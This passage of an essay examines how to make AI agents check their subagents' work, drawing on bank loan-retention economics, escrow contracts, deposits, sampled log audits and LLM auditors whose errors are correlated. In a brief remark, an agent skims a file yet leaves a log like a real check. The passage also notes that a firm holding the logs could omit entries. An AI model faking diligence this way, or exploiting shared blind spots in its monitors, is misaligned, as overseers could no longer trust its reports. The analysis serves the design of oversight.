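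An individual copy of an AI agent has no future of its own to protect. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law therefore also needs "thick" identification, a way to pick out lasting units with stable goals that can respond to rewards and penalties. They expect A-corps to provide it. Until something does, a shared record can discipline only the firm that profits from it.

### What code can bind

A bank that promises to keep its share of a loan may find it profitable to sell the share later. Software can make some promises harder to break. Under the draft escrow standard, neither the client nor the provider can withdraw the money once the client has funded the job, and optional add-on programs cannot block the refund after the deadline. A firm could lock up a deposit in the same way, and it could not gradually sell its stake as the bank does in Hu and Varas's model.

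The lock's reliability depends on the people who control the code. In the standard's reference version, an administrator can replace the contract's program. The administrator can also raise the platform's fee to as much as the whole payment, and the contract applies whatever fee is in force when the evaluator approves the work. The fee could therefore change after the client and provider have agreed to it and the money is locked. Whoever deploys the contract can prevent this by giving up the administrator's powers or by delaying any change. The version on the test network delays changes to the evaluator's fee by two days.

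The standard allows the client to be the evaluator, but the lock then protects the provider less. The client can receive the work, leave it unapproved until the deadline and take its money back. The standard suggests recording a mildly negative mark against a client that does this, but the mark has little effect if the client can easily get a new identity.

A deposit also has to stay locked until mistakes are discovered. If a firm locks $20 and half of its errors are discovered only after the money is released, it expects to lose $10 on a failure, which is too little to justify the $2 check. It would have to lock about $27 or keep the money locked for longer.

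The contract's code can show which account paid the deposit, but not who would bear its loss. The money may be a loan from a parent company, or the firm may have insured it. The client sees the same deposit in each case, just as a loan buyer sees the same retained share whether or not the bank has bought a credit default swap on it. In this respect, a deposit binds an agent no better than a retained share binds a bank, and possibly worse, because the escrow standard doesn't require the parties to identify themselves.

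Code is more dependable as a limit on what an agent can do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie an agent to an accountable human owner and expire automatically. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype that combines such limited permissions with identity and payment. In tests, the prototype handled 17 of 19 kinds of failure, and one of the other two is a limitation of the design. These limits reduce the damage a careless agent can do, but they give it no more reason to check its subagents' work.

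### Seeing the checking directly

Gorton and Pennacchi argued that if buyers can see a bank's monitoring, they can pay for it, and the bank doesn't need to keep a share of the loan or have a reputation. Agents seem well suited to meeting this condition because software can record every instruction, tool call and reply. A client could then look up whether the delegating agent ran the tests or opened the subagent's files.

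Reading every log is expensive, but the client can read a sample. If it audits one task in five, deterring an agent from skipping a $2 check requires a loss of at least $10 when it is caught, so forfeiting a $10 fee would be enough. If it audits one in twenty, the loss has to be $40. Occasional audits can therefore make the stake smaller than the earlier $53, which applied when users noticed only one failure in four, but they do not remove the need for one.

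The third ERC-8004 registry is meant to make checks visible in a more formal way. Its designers suggest that validators with deposits at risk could rerun the task, a cryptographic proof could show that a particular model produced the output, or secure hardware could certify the computation. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on the main networks by mid-May. Proofs and secure hardware would show which model ran, which would help with the stale records described above, but the right model can still give a wrong answer. Rerunning the task is closer to a real check, although two careful runs of a language model can give different results.

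The firm whose diligence is in question usually keeps the logs, so it can leave things out. It would be tempted to do so unless a court or insurer treated a missing entry as a missing check. Even a complete log shows only that a check took place. Unless somebody examines the log closely, an agent that reads the first lines of a file and approves it leaves much the same record as one that reads the file properly.

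The auditor of an AI agent's logs will often be another language model, because agents produce more logs than people can read. The audit is worth less if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the agent, and most of the evidence suggests that models share mistakes, even models from different companies.

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agreed more if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.
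- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two different kinds of AI judge and found that they went wrong in the same places.

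Averaging three equally good forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 is worth about as much as consulting 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates their shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The study of judges has a similar weakness. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, and its data were not enough to separate the possible causes.

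A panel of different models can still be better than one judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Verga and colleagues in which a jury of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on several benchmarks, but it warns that all members of a panel may respond to the same misleading feature. Using a different company's model as the auditor also avoids a known bias, since models tend to favour the output of related models.

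A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread tried using a panel of Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek as an escrow evaluator. Two of the models approved a piece of work and one rejected it for lack of evidence. The evaluator then rejected the job because its rule required more agreement. A rule like this catches errors on which the models differ, but it will sometimes refuse payment for good work. If all three models miss the same error, the evaluator releases the money and the log shows three successful checks.
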